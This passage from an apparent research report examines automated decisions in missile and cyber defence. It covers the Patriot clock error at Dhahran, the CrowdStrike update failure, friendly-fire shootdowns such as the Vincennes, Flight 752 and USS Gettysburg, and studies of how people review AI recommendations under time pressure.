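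Choosing the fallback is easier in cyber defence, where isolating a single laptop for 20 minutes does little harm, than in missile defence, where no option is harmless. Holding fire is the better default near a civilian airport in peacetime, but it could be fatal at a base under attack. Commanders therefore have to choose the fallback beforehand, weighing the same harms they weigh when setting the action threshold.

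The fallback also has to fail in different cases from the main system. Butler and Finelli warned that engineers cannot assume this, even when separate teams write the programs. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 by having 27 programmers separately write a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They ran each version on a million cases. In 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, far more than independent mistakes would produce, probably because some inputs were hard for everyone. A fallback that uses a different sensor gives more protection than a second program that reads the same radar.

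### Proving that the answer will be on time

A correct answer is no use if it arrives after the last moment to fire, so engineers also need proof about timing. They work out the longest time each program can take, then add the longest delay that other programs can cause.

Suppose a processor updates every track once every 100 milliseconds and runs the classifier in the time left over. The classifier needs at most 150 milliseconds of computing. If updating the tracks takes at most 40 milliseconds, the classifier finishes within 270 milliseconds, which covers its own 150 and three interruptions of 40. In a larger raid, updates might take 70 milliseconds, and the classifier would then be interrupted up to five times and take up to 500 milliseconds. If updates take 95 milliseconds, only 5 milliseconds remain in each period, and classification can take three seconds.

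The proof therefore holds only up to the number of tracks it assumes. Beyond that number, the delay can grow very quickly, and an attacker may launch hundreds of cheap drones to cause this. A radar classifier suits this kind of analysis if it performs the same calculations on every input. A language model's answer can be 50 words long or 5,000, so engineers have to limit its length and decide what happens when an answer reaches the limit.

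### Parnas's objection

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles. He argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody would ever be able to trust the software.

Parnas began his argument with the specification. Programmers would need to know how enemy warheads and decoys behaved, but the enemy would hide this and change it. Testing could not make up for the missing knowledge. An engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will carry the loads in between, because a slightly heavier lorry has a slightly larger effect. In software, one wrong digit can completely change what a program does, and there are too many possible states to test them all. Parnas thought large programs become dependable mainly because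 people use them, find the errors and repair them. The missile shield would get no realistic use before a nuclear war, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to repair the software.

The panel Parnas had left, known as the Eastport group, replied that the system could be designed so that many groups of weapons fought almost independently. Engineers could then test a few groups and infer how the whole would perform. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as an enormous system that worked reliably. That comparison is weak, because millions of people used the network every day and engineers repaired its faults. The Eastport group's argument is better, because separate groups are easier to test and limit the damage from a single broken computer. But if every group runs the same software, a decoy that fools one will probably fool all of them. Batteries that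 don't coordinate also waste interceptors on the same targets. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas, judging that there was a significant chance of a catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war.

Parnas's argument has since weakened for some defences but not for others. Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Aegis system have all been used against missiles in combat. DOT&E described the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of these battles as highly valuable for improving the software, which is the process of use and repair that Parnas had in mind. But the benefit depends on sharing the results, and DOT&E has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance. Cyber-defence software gets realistic use every day, but the defence against intercontinental missiles has had none, so his objection still applies to it almost unchanged.

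### A third of a second

A fatal failure in use can also reveal an error. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was on duty but did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense: Software Problem Led to System Failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia* (1992), the U.S. General Accounting Office traced the failure to the battery's clock.

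After a first detection, Patriot's software predicted where the missile should appear next and examined only that part of the sky. For this it needed an accurate time. The clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. The computer cut it off after 24 bits, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

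3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

When a Scud hit Dhahran in 1991, the Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours and its timing was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The US audit office calculated that the error shifted the radar's search area by 687 metres, so the radar looked in the wrong place, found nothing and dropped the track. The shift would have been only 55 metres after 8 hours, but after 20 hours it would have been 137 metres, which was already enough to lose the missile.

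The software needed only the difference between two times, so the error should mostly have cancelled out. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that the error remained because an earlier update had introduced a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the program. The software was therefore subtracting a wrong time from a nearly right one.

Patriot's designers had expected crews to move the system often and run it for a few hours at a time, but the crew at Dhahran had left it on for days, and its clock drifted. Three thousand trials would not have found this fault if testers had restarted the computer before each one. A proof of the tracking method that assumed exact arithmetic would also have missed it. A simple monitor that compared the clock with another one could have detected the drift, and restarting the computer would have reset the clock.

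The Army already knew about the problem because Israeli crews had reported on 11 February that accuracy fell after 8 hours. Programmers finished a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February the Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a limit. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### Shipping the change

A fast software update can be just as harmful as the slow one was at Dhahran, and a changing threat puts developers under pressure to be fast. After recent attacks, the Missile Defense Agency changed the software for THAAD's radar and fire control. DOT&E wrote that these changes should go through appropriate operational testing.

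In principle, each change to the system invalidates the earlier test evidence. If developers release a new version every two weeks, running 3,000 failure-free trials on each version means more than 200 trials a day, which is possible in a simulator but not in live tests. A small change often leaves most of the old evidence valid, but the mixed conversions in Patriot came from a small change.

The cyber-security company CrowdStrike caused the best-known failure of this kind on 19 July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The software had not mistaken harmless machines for infected ones and isolated them.

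The update was a small file of instructions for recognising a new kind of attack. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the file referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program that read it supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory it was not allowed to read, and Windows crashed. Earlier files and those used in the company's tests had the same mismatch, but it caused no harm because they allowed any value in the last position. An automatic checker, which also contained a mistake, approved the new file.

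CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many computers had already crashed and could not start properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the program, but that setting didn't apply to files of this kind, so they received the update anyway. The company treated such files as data and released them faster than changes to its code. Missile defences have a close equivalent in their libraries of enemy missiles, which engineers will want to change overnight when a new weapon appears. Classing code updates as risky and data updates as safe is therefore poor protection.

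Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if it is faulty. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 and could have stopped the release. It has since adopted staged releases for this type of update and given customers more control over when they receive it.

A missile defence under attack has less time to install updates in stages, and delay may do more harm. Suppose a new decoy lets 20% of missiles through. An update would cut this to 5%, but it has a 2% chance of disabling every battery that installs it. If all the batteries install it, an average of about 7% of missiles get through instead of 20%, but if the update disables them, every missile does. If only half the batteries install it at first, the average is about 13%, and 60% get through if the update disables that half. A commander who can withstand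 somewhat more missiles getting through on the first night, but not all of them, should update half the batteries first and update the rest after those have worked for a few hours.

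## What went wrong when air-defence crews had seconds to decide?

Tests leave out situations nobody thought of, so mistakes in real operations are the other main source of evidence about these systems. In the best-known cases, air-defence forces shot down friendly jets or airliners they had mistaken for attackers. Some of the crews had minutes rather than seconds, and their own equipment held readings that could have shown them their mistake in time.

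### Patriot's two modes

Patriot has two modes, semi-automatic and automatic. In semi-automatic mode, an operator authorises each shot. The psychologist Hawley describes this mode as only slightly more automated than Hawk, the system that came before Patriot. In automatic mode, the crew can halt an engagement but has few other ways to influence what the software does.

Before the Army fielded Patriot, Hawley took part in studies suggesting that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The Army initially instructed crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a Scud was too fast and complicated for a person to direct. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, though there were anecdotal reports of close calls, and Hawley thinks the Army became complacent. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished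 paper on the problems of supervising automated air defences. More than a decade later, a specialist on the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

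According to the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the jet an electronic request to identify itself, got no reply and fired. The board thought the jet's identification equipment had probably failed. It also criticised the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and found that the crew had trained on generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms.

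Commanders then tried to add a check. They left the software in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false track, which the software reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from a headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the crews to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the false target, it switched on its own seeker, which found a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed the pilot.

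Nobody had chosen to shoot at that aircraft, and Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit it. He thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The crew in the earlier Patriot-like example had 16 seconds to decide, which is very little time to work out the combined effect of two settings. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, since it seemed obvious only afterwards that the track was false.

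The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the order effectively ended Patriot's role in the fighting. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that.

### Two mistakes in 11 engagements

*Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in all. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18%, destroyed friendly jets. Hawley's 2017 paper is less exact, reporting two friendly shootdowns in 11 ballistic missile engagements.

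With only 11 engagements, the long-run share of mistaken engagements could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. That share also doesn't measure how often Patriot misidentified the friendly aircraft it saw. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two fatal mistakes in two million observations would be a rate of one per million. Even a rate that low could make almost a fifth of Patriot's engagements wrong, because real missiles were so rare.

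Hawley partly blames the software, whose rules were too brittle for ambiguous tracks. He blames the Army more, because it encouraged crews to trust the system unquestioningly and trained them in fixed drills that gave them little practice at challenging how it labelled a track. He also thinks people are poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for his inquiry described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if it is officially under human control.

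He had warned the Army about this for years, so he was not a neutral investigator. But the Army's own board reached a similar view. According to Armed Forces Journal, the board criticised rote training and the "blind faith in technology" of Patriot's developers and users.

Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which an operator must explicitly approve each engagement. This is clearer than the standby arrangement, because a crew can prepare its launchers without also permitting them to fire. Training changed less, and when Hawley wrote in 2017, similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He does not oppose automation, and accepts that a large raid could overwhelm a crew that insists on checking every shot.

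### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The flight lasted about seven minutes. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat.

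The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its own measurements, so investigators could compare them with the crew's reports.

| | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing through about 12,000 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification code | Civilian | Military, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from another aircraft at the airport. An operator seems to have left his equipment trained on that spot after the airliner moved away. After hearing "F-14", some crew members reported a height and speed that fitted an attack. Fogarty's team concluded that stress and expectation might have led them to distort the data unconsciously. An officer did warn the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

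The equipment made the mistake easier. The ship's large displays did not show height, so crew members had to read it as a changing number on a small screen. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway suggested another cause. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's height, so the crew may have believed the system and still been wrong about the airliner.

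### A radar facing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian battery near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The battery was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization reported that the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign its radar with north. Every direction on the display was therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but on the screen it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west, and the operator took it for a cruise missile.

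By the same account, he tried to report the track about 25 seconds after detecting it. The message never reached the coordination centre, whose approval he needed. He fired about 20 seconds later without an answer, then fired a second missile. A Revolutionary Guard commander had said soon after the shootdown that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Even by the longer account, he had less than a minute, and without a working link he had to choose between breaking the rules and letting through what he believed was a missile.

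Outsiders could not check this account as thoroughly as investigators checked the Vincennes recordings. A Canadian government forensic team called the account misleading and superficial. The team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but it blamed the authorities for leaving the airspace open to airliners while air-defence crews were expecting an attack. Closing the airspace that night would have protected the passengers even with the misaligned radar, the failed message and the operator's mistake.

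A paper on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that both the Vincennes and the Tor-M1 were set to the wrong level of automation because of how their users judged whether they were in a conflict. That can't be the whole explanation, because a person decided to fire in each case, and the aircraft's height and speed were recorded correctly on the Vincennes.

### "Stop shooting at us"

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Navy released its investigation a year later.

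The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg's identification system, which relies on coded replies from aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks. According to the investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the system's information was sometimes out of date and some replies did not appear at all.

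A new shift took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the identification system was malfunctioning. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The crew also thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. They tagged the two jets "unknown" and came to believe they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

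The Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

Seck reports that the battle watch captain, an officer monitoring the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. This delay came after the first launch, so it does not show how long the Gettysburg's captain had to decide. An immediate order might still have prevented the second shot, and the investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped that shot.

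The investigation found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The investigation also called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

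The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain strongly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days.

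The label "unknown" was accurate, given what the ship's systems could establish. It was closer to an abstention than to a false alarm, and the crew relied on their expectations to decide what the contact was. Some of them may have treated the missing replies as evidence of an attack, which is reasonable only if the identification system works.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unknown track has a 10% chance of being a missile and that the system normally fails to show a reply from 2% of friendly jets. A missile never replies, so silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, and it raises the probability of a missile to 85%. If a fault makes the system miss half of the replies, silence is only twice as likely from a missile, and the probability is 18%. A new shift that isn't told about the fault would put the probability at 85% when it should be 18%.

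### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, first said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had fired by mistake. Many people took this to mean missile batteries on the ground.

The next day, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. In TWZ, Rogoway (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they had bombed an American base in Kuwait and caused the confusion. Binnie's (2026) *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* noted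 that the single-fighter account remained uncorroborated. In December, Abraham's (2026) *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

The case is weak evidence about automation. If the fighter account is right, a pilot fired the missiles, and no battery's software recommended the shots. No public account establishes what the pilot saw on the display or whether the F-15s were sending identification codes. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a second loss in the same war, with a preliminary finding that another American aircraft mistakenly targeted an F-16 on 4 December. Both cases show that forces with modern equipment still misidentify friendly jets, but they don't show whether a machine's advice contributed.

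### Sorting the causes

The table leaves out Kuwait because too little is known.

| Incident | Bad data | Wrong label | Confusing settings | Deference to the machine | Poor training or procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No identification reply | Software: anti-radiation missile | None found | Crew accepted the label | Little practice with false alarms |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Interference created a false track | Software: ballistic missile | "Ready" meant "fire" | Crews trusted the track | Rote drills |
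| Vincennes, 1988 | Stray military code | Crew: F-14 | Height hard to read, track number reused | Crew contradicted correct data | Reports went unchecked |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Misaligned radar | Operator: cruise missile | None reported | Operator trusted the display | Radar not realigned, shot not approved |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Missing replies, poor data link | Crew: cruise missile | None reported | Crew assumed that the equipment worked | Little joint training, fault not passed on |

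Bad data contributed to every case. In four, the equipment failed or misled the crew about something basic, such as where an aircraft was or whether it had replied, before anyone had to judge whether the aircraft was hostile. A confidence score computed from the same data could have been misleadingly high.

Deference to the computer explains less of what went wrong than Hawley's account of Patriot might suggest. The crew of the Vincennes reported that the aircraft was descending while the ship's own data showed it climbing. Telling them to be more sceptical of the computer could have made things worse. They needed to be more sceptical of one another's reports and to have an easy way to check them against the radar data.

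### The decisions nobody investigates

The evidence for these causes comes only from decisions that ended badly, because public inquiries are rare when a crew quickly shoots down a real missile, or holds fire and a friendly jet lands safely.

Inquiries into friendly-fire shootdowns cannot show on their own whether crews should be more sceptical of a system's recommendations, because they examine only the failures. Suppose a system recommends firing 1,000 times, at real attackers in 990 cases and at friendly aircraft in ten. If crews accept every recommendation, they shoot down ten friendly aircraft, and inquiries find deference in all ten cases. But the crews also deferred in the 990 cases that went well. If more sceptical crews catch eight of the ten mistakes but also reject 5% of the correct recommendations, they save eight friendly aircraft and fail to fire at about 50 real attackers.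 Scepticism might still be right if shooting down a friendly aircraft does far more harm than failing to fire at an attacker.

Investigators do sometimes study failures to fire, as they did with Patriot at Dhahran. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles. The ship did not defend itself, and 37 sailors died. The captain of the Vincennes, who was in the same waters 14 months later, knew what could happen if he waited.

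Correct decisions are harder to find in the record, but the Vincennes case includes one. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, watched the same airliner and judged that it was no threat, noting among other things that it was not using a targeting radar. Both captains judged the same aircraft in the same few minutes, so comparing their decisions is more informative than studying another accident would be. The comparison is limited because the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes, which was also in a gun battle.

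The Red Sea campaign could supply far more evidence. According to Seck, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg's mistake. Records of what the software showed and what crews did on the other nights, including when they held fire, could reveal how often deferring to the software helped.

### Would a better AI have held fire?

A better classifier would have been most likely to help in the Tornado case. An aircraft returning to its base resembles an anti-radiation missile in some respects but not others, and software trained on both might have given the crew a lower probability of attack. But its training data would have needed to include friendly jets whose identification equipment had failed, and developers could easily have left those out.

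It might also have recognised the false missile track in the second Patriot case as interference, particularly if it could compare several radars. But it would not have changed what "ready" meant, so an equally confusing order could have sent an interceptor at the next false track the classifier failed to catch. Weapon Safe addressed that problem without improving the software's target recognition.

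Simple software features could have exposed the contradiction between the Vincennes crew's reports and the radar. The main display could have shown the word "climbing", or an alarm could have sounded when a spoken or typed report disagreed with the radar. A more advanced system might have repeated the crew's error if it had accepted an operator's identification of the aircraft as an "F-14" as fact.

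A classifier fed by the misaligned radar would also have received the wrong direction for Flight 752, but it could still have used the aircraft's altitude, which was much higher than a cruise missile usually flies. Software could also have detected the misalignment, because earlier departures from the airport would all have appeared in the wrong part of the sky. That check would have had to run before the airliner took off, when there was time to realign the radar.

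The Gettysburg investigation found that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly, The Washington Times reports. Software that tracked each jet from take-off, even through gaps in the data link, might have combined those data points. A warning that the identification system was unreliable would have helped the new shift, with or without AI. The Navy later found that the software behind the identification problem was faulty across its fleet, and TWZ reports that the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting this and other defects in Aegis. A new AI connected to the same software would have been missing the same replies on every ship.

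None of these improvements would have made the captain listen to a warning or his subordinates press it harder. Better software could make both less likely. Hawley observes that long periods of success lead operators to check less. If the software's error rate fell from one track in 100 to one in 10,000, a crew might serve a whole deployment without seeing a mistake, and so get no practice at catching one.

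## Can a person catch a wrong recommendation in seconds?

A crew that has never seen its software make a mistake must still recognise the first one, perhaps within 16 seconds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own actions (which an exhausted operator lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly.

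Knowledge is the hardest of these to provide in a few seconds. The reviewer needs evidence the software did not use, time to read it and the skill to judge it. An operator who looks only at the radar picture that misled the classifier will probably be misled too. A list of aircraft due back, a radio call or a second radar could expose the mistake. In cyber defence, an analyst can phone an employee to ask whether a strange login was theirs, but that takes minutes. The reviewer also loses the power to stop the action once the interceptor has hit or the software has shut down a factory.

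### When a reviewer makes things worse

Suppose a reviewer stops 30% of wrong recommendations but also blocks 5% of correct ones. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. As before, C_false is the harm from a false alarm and C_miss the harm from a miss. The review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes:

0.30 × e × C_false > 0.05 × (1 − e) × C_miss

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations to act. The last three columns give the net effect of the review, counting the less harmful mistake as 1 unit of harm.

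| Wrong recommendations | Wrong actions stopped | Correct actions blocked | Mistakes equally harmful | Wrong action 20 times worse | Blocked action 20 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 better | 1,160 better | 740 worse |
| 10 | 3 | 50 | 47 worse | 10 better | 987 worse |
| 1 | 0.3 | 50 | 50 worse | 44 worse | 999 worse |

If carrying out a wrong action and blocking a correct one are equally harmful, this reviewer helps only when more than 14% of the recommendations are wrong. If carrying out a wrong action is 20 times worse, as when a battery might hit a friendly aircraft, the reviewer helps when more than 0.8% are wrong. If blocking a correct action is 20 times worse, as it may be when the action is isolating an office laptop, the reviewer helps only when more than 77% are wrong.

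Improving the software can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful. When the number of wrong recommendations falls from ten to one, the reviewer can catch at most one error but still blocks about 50 correct actions.

One remedy is to send the reviewer only the doubtful cases. Suppose the software marks 50 of the 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these include eight of the ten wrong ones. On average, the reviewer then stops 2.4 wrong actions and blocks 2.1 correct ones, compared with 50 correct ones blocked when every recommendation is reviewed. This depends on the software marking the right cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of one system's cases and 39.2% of the other's.

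People may also need more than the software's own output to judge doubtful cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but did not clearly improve it when the model was wrong. Even on these low-confidence questions, people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

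### What people do with advice in a hurry

In the closest public experiment to an air-defence decision, people had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made some of the advice wrong.

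On the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 8% of cases and civilians in about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. These rates are encouraging, but all the participants had made up their own minds before seeing the advice, unlike a crew that first sees a track already labelled "missile". The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, and the study does not establish that training explains the gap between the two groups.

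The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where people kept a first answer that already agreed with the AI.

Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 experienced clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. A recorded voice described each case for about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had 30 more seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI support in some cases, an AI display that summarised the findings in others, and a display that also recommended treatment in the rest. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

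The clinicians made the right decision about 56% of the time without AI, and about two-thirds of the time with both the summary and the recommendations. The AI did not slow them down. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions, but it was not clearly worse than the summary with recommendations, so the experiment can't show that the recommendations caused the gain.

The timings suggest that the recommendations had little influence. In a third of the decisions, the clinician had moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a wrong recommendation appeared in time, 2 of 71 decisions changed from right to wrong. When a correct one appeared, 15 of 203 changed from wrong to right and 51 stayed wrong. Advice that comes after people have decided may do little harm but also correct few mistakes.

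Advice can influence people more when they see it before forming their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction first and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In another, people answered first, and those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's advice. People in a hurry may stay with whichever answer they had first. However, the effect of time pressure is not settled. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites some experiments in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced it.

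Narrowing the choices can make people faster and more accurate. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone get into trouble ten times. They had seven seconds to choose an action, and an AI left them six, four, two or one to choose from. People with one option made the best decisions and made them fastest. This is unsurprising, because the AI always left the right option available in the nine scored rounds. Those with one option also felt less responsible when the drone crashed. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, but were no more accurate.

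Participants could also refuse every option, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. This low rate shows how easily an approval screen with one button could produce a record of near-perfect agreement, even if nobody had checked the advice. It does not show that participants were unable to refuse, because refusing would not have saved the drone.

### Why reliable aids are hard to use well

People often do worse with a good aid than the aid would do alone. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), online participants watched six ships on a simplified naval display and tried to identify the one hunting or shadowing their own ship. An imperfect aid highlighted the most likely suspect. Participants found the hostile ship faster and more often with the aid, but still did worse than if they had always followed it. Explaining the aid's choice made little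 difference.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports the same pattern from a larger analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one example, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%.

Suppose an aid is right 96% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they choose between "missile" and "aircraft", they disagree in 22.4% of cases, and the aid is right in 86% of those. If the person settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is right 88% of the time, less often than the aid alone. The person should overrule the aid only when they have unusually strong evidence, such as a pilot's voice on the radio.

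Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance, but people still fell well short of the best they and the aid could have achieved together. Their reluctance to use the aid was most appropriate when the aid was poor. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that people treat the aid as a teammate, following some of its advice but feeling they should contribute something themselves, even when this makes the result worse.

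People differ widely in how accurate they are with AI help. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports a face-matching experiment in which the average person with AI help was less accurate than the AI alone, but 46% of participants did at least as well as the AI. An air-defence force could test its operators and assign reviewing to those who, with AI help, are more accurate than the AI alone.

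Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation can help people judge it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice when the display showed this reasoning, but telling them whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not help. A crew therefore needs practice in using a confidence score, even a well-calibrated one. A clearer display can also give reviewers false assurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

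### When errors are rare

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, varies between settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the studies that found the bias had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. Those studies may exaggerate the problem for air-defence crews, who have training and a strong reason to care.

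But even experts tend to overlook things they rarely see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people searched images for targets such as tumours or weapons. Making the targets rare raised the share people missed from 10% to 30–40%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. When targets are rare, people can mostly still tell them from their surroundings, but they need more evidence before reporting one. An operator whose software is almost always right may likewise need more evidence before calling a recommendation wrong.

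Attention also fades during a shift. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that trained and motivated analysts can start to get worse at spotting threats in under 20 minutes. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the analyst with harmless alerts before the real attack.

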